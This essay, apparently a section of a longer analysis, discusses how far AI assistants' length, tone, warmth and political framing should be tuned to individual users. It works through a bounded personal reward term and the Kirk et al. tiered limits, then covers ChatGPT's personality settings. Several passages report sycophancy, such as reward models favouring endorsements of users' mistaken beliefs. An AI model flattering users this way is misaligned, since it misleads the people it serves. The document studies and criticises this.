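| Political framing | No | Rarely | Hard to say | No | No | Only if the user asks for it openly |
| Medical advice | No | Often late | Often not | Not always | No | Wording only |
| Refusal of dangerous requests | No | Perhaps too late | Often not | No | No | No |

These ratings are also analysis, and some depend on the setting. A robot that needs a third of a metre to stop shouldn't come closer than that to anyone, whatever its owner prefers. Medical advice mostly affects the patient, but advice about an infection or a sick child affects others too.

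### Length, warmth and politics

A recent change to ChatGPT suggests that reply length isn't purely a matter of taste, even though it looks like the easiest case for text. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests on HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average reply shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. The score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set of questions from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI adjusts the main score for length, so the drop probably reflects more than the word count. Factual errors also became more common on all six of OpenAI's measures, though they remained rarer than in the August model.

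OpenAI changed length and flattery together, and for all users of the model, so the results don't show that brevity caused the errors or what a personal length setting would do. But a developer can't assume that shortening an answer leaves its substance alone. One precaution is to set the length to

max(Lᵤ, Lₘ(x)), where Lᵤ is the user's preferred length and Lₘ(x) is the least that question x requires

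If a safe answer about a medicine takes 60 words, a user who prefers 40 words gets 60, but they still get 40 when they ask about a film. The hard part is estimating the minimum safe length, which can't be inferred from the user's past choices.

Warmth is normally a matter of tone, but it becomes a hard case when the user is distressed. OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* gives sample replies to someone who asks whether they are overthinking a message that went unanswered for an hour. In the "Efficient" style, ChatGPT points out that the user is inferring intent from silence. In the "Friendly" style, it adds that the worry is no moral failing. Users can ordinarily choose between these by taste, but if the user is close to a crisis, the colder reply may discourage them from saying so. The warmer reply risks making the user rely on the assistant instead of on other people, and they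 may like it more for that reason.

OpenAI reports in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. It reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%, and its tests now cover emotional reliance. A sensible division would let users choose how effusive the wording is but keep the recognition of distress and the pointers to help the same for everyone.

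Even that division may be hard to maintain. Infobae also reports that the score on OpenAI's mental-health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68 after the Luna update, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was similar, the drop is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reducing flattery may have removed some useful support, although the shorter replies or the factual errors could also be responsible.

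Political framing fails most of the conditions, but banning any adaptation of it to individual users would go too far. A user who asks for the best conservative case for a policy knows that they are getting one side. A personal reward model that has learned to favour conservative arguments could lead an assistant to give the same text in reply to a neutral question, and the user might take it for a balanced answer. A rule based only on the answer's text can't distinguish the two cases.

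### A limit on the personal term

Gârbacea states her idea of bounded personalisation in words. The formula and derivation below are an analysis of one way to put it into practice. Let the personal reward be a shared reward plus a personal term of limited size:

rᵤ(x, y) = r₀(x, y) + dᵤ(x, y), with −c ≤ dᵤ(x, y) ≤ c

Suppose the shared reward puts answer a ahead of answer b by a gap g. For user u, the gap becomes

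g + dᵤ(x, a) − dᵤ(x, b)

The personal term can lower the gap between a and b by at most 2c, which happens when it is −c for a and +c for b. The user's gap is therefore at least g − 2c, so if g is greater than 2c, no user's personal term can reverse the order. With c = 0.5, a shared gap of 1.2 shrinks to 0.2 at worst, and the order stays the same. A shared gap of 0.6 can become −0.4, which reverses the order.

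If the shared reward fits the pooled choices between two answers exactly, the Bradley–Terry model shows how large a majority each gap represents:

| Share of people who prefer a | Shared gap | Smallest gap for any user, with c = 0.5 | Can the personal term reverse the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.59 | Yes |
| 65% | 0.60 | −0.40 | Yes |
| 77% | 1.20 | 0.20 | No |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.94 | No |

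The cautious users in the 60/40 example can get the answer they prefer, but a minority smaller than 1/(1 + e^(2c)), or 27%, can't. So the limit leaves the reward model uncorrected for the users it misrepresents most. To serve a 5% minority, the developer would have to set c above 1.47. But a user could then overturn a factual correction that nearly 95% of people prefer, because the formula treats questions of fact and questions of taste the same way.

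The limit also protects users only where the shared reward is right. If the shared reward favours a popular misconception by 1.2, a user who knows better can't reverse that either. This is a realistic worry, because Shapira and colleagues found that pooled reward models scored endorsements of a user's mistaken belief higher on roughly a third of questions.

A personal term that depends only on style can still put a false answer ahead of a true one if its limit is generous, because answers usually differ in several ways at once. It is guaranteed to keep the shared order only between answers in the same style. Suppose a long answer gives the right dose, a short one gives the wrong dose, and the shared reward favours the long one by 0.6. For a user who likes brevity, the personal term could be −0.5 for the long answer and +0.5 for the short one. The short answer would then lead by 0.4, although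 the user never expressed a preference for wrong doses. The separate check described earlier would prevent this if it recognised the short answer as false.

Even when the personal term preserves the order of two answers, a tuned policy may produce the worse one. For example, if the starting policy gives both answers equally often, the shared reward gap is 1.2 and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, tuning on the shared reward makes the worse answer appear about once in 160,000 replies. If the personal term shrinks the gap to 0.2, the worse answer appears in 12% of replies. The guarantee that the order is preserved is more useful for best-of-several selection, where the better answer is chosen whenever it is among the candidates.

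Unlike shrinkage, the limit c doesn't weaken as a user gives more feedback, so someone who consistently rewards flattery can't escape it.

### Who should set the limits?

A formula doesn't settle who chooses c or which answers to screen out. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers, each with a different decision-maker:

| Tier | What it covers | Who sets it |
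|---|---|---|
| One: immutable restrictions | Responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | National or supranational law, which the model's provider must implement |
| Two: optional restrictions and requirements | Whatever an organisation decides to forbid or require, such as a company style guide | The model's provider, or the company that builds an application on it |
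| Three: tailored requirements | The kinds of response a user wants | The user |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the provider blocks advice on making bombs, neither an application company nor a user can unblock it. Requirements work the same way as restrictions, so a company could require several viewpoints whenever someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. Kirk and colleagues would have the model refuse most requests that break a Tier One rule, but suggest that a warning, an explanation or an offer of support may be enough for Tier Two. They give tone and style as examples of attributes that users could control completely.

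The revised version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), describes the tiers as legal bounds, discretionary organisational bounds and a remaining zone in which users are free. Under the organisational bounds, one developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions. The user's zone includes reading level, style and what the assistant remembers. The revision also suggests that Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that harms nobody else, whereas Sandel and Habermas might require personalisation to serve the common good.

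The tiers establish who decides but give little guidance on what to decide. Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should determine a risk's tier, except for content that is already illegal. They also acknowledge that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly available model without the restrictions set in the upper tiers.

Gârbacea's later framework fills part of the gap. It is stricter about accuracy than the tiers are, because no user can change the accuracy requirement. Kirk and colleagues tie Tier One to illegality, but a mistaken answer about a medicine is often legal, so protection against it would depend on a company's choices in Tier Two. Gârbacea suggests that open deliberation, with a way to contest the results, could make such limits legitimate, but she doesn't say who would organise it.

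### What ChatGPT lets users change

ChatGPT's settings in late 2026 broadly follow this division. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes four qualities that users can turn up or down: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. These controls date from December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. In October 2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) counted five settings, presumably including the separate menu of personalities.

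None of the four changes length directly. OpenAI specifies that less warmth or enthusiasm should leave a reply as long and complete as before, which keeps a user's preference about tone from affecting the content. Users who want shorter replies can choose the "Efficient" personality or ask for them in their own instructions.

OpenAI states that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or its safety rules. If someone with the "Friendly" personality asks for code or an email, the style follows the request and its context rather than the personality. The setting therefore mainly affects the person who chose it, as the condition about costs requires.

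Another feature, writing-style imitation, affects text meant for other people. ChatGPT can learn a user's style from emails, messages and files in connected apps, according to Business Today's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now mimic your writing style*. Claude's Styles feature relies on samples that the user uploads or pastes in, as Phonandroid's *ChatGPT apprend à écrire comme vous* reports. Supplying samples takes more effort, but users know exactly what the assistant has learned from. In both cases, users can catch a bad imitation by reading the draft before they send it.

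Companies that build on OpenAI's models have their own controls, which correspond to Tier Two. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* shows them how to set tone, structure and level of detail through instructions that apply to every conversation.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, sets the limits on individual calibration. An earlier version prioritized user and developer control within clear boundaries, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that it also let developers override the default of political neutrality but did not let them deceive people. The October 2026 revision removed most detailed style rules so that tone can follow each person's preferences, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*.

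According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision left the spec's red lines unchanged. Below them are principles that a user can override explicitly, and weaker guidelines that implicit signals can override. That distinction would suit personal reward models, since a preference inferred from past choices is an implicit signal. Such a preference could reasonably change a guideline on style, but a user would have to explicitly ask to override a stronger principle.

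These settings show what one company lets users adjust, but not whether it chose correctly. They also depend on the company's other decisions. OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT's conversational and work modes in December 2026, and TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes an early user who had lost the personality they had built up. A few complaints don't show how common this is, but users can undo an unwelcome change only if the company keeps the old behaviour available.

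### Does it work only for bounded, low-stakes quantities?

The comfort studies and the research on sycophancy both give this claim some support. People soon notice and correct an uncomfortable temperature, but they often approve of answers that mislead them. Letting users control emojis but not safety rules also fits the claim, although a company may have commercial or legal reasons for that choice.

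However, a bounded quantity can still be unsuitable for individual calibration. An insulin dose is a single number with known limits, but nobody should set it by asking which dose the patient likes. Putting political framing on a left-to-right scale would not make it harmless either. Length and layout are suitable mainly because the user's approval is good evidence of a good result.

The word "only" is also too strong, because individual calibration doesn't have to rely on approval. A doctor can fit an insulin dose to one patient by measuring their blood sugar. An optician asks which of two lenses looks clearer, then checks the answer with a letter chart. An assistant could adapt an explanation of a medicine to one patient, then test whether they understood how to take it. Gârbacea argues that healthcare communication must adapt to a patient's literacy and culture, and that legal and financial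 guidance must take account of individual circumstances and risk tolerance. The stakes in these subjects are high, and treating everyone alike would be a mistake.

Some unbounded qualities can also be left to individual calibration. Nobody can list all the ways a poem or joke can vary, but its quality depends mostly on whether the reader likes it, and a bad one wastes only a few seconds. The case of the grieving user who wanted religious comfort is similar, provided they can ask for it openly.

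A more defensible claim is that approval alone is enough when errors are minor, visible and reversible, affect nobody else, and concern something that is largely a matter of the user's taste. In other cases, individual calibration needs evidence of accuracy or outcomes. Even where fitting to approval is acceptable, it may offer little benefit, since individual tuning beat pooled tuning by very little in *PRISM-X*.

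Two findings would count against the revised claim. The first would be that, in a trial, a reward model fitted only to users' choices made their medical answers more accurate than a pooled model did, even after every user could ask for the wording they wanted. The second would be that users who set their own reply length understood less or made more mistakes, even with a minimum that kept the essential information in. A developer could test the second by randomly assigning users to a personal or a common length and checking both what they understood and which answers they liked.
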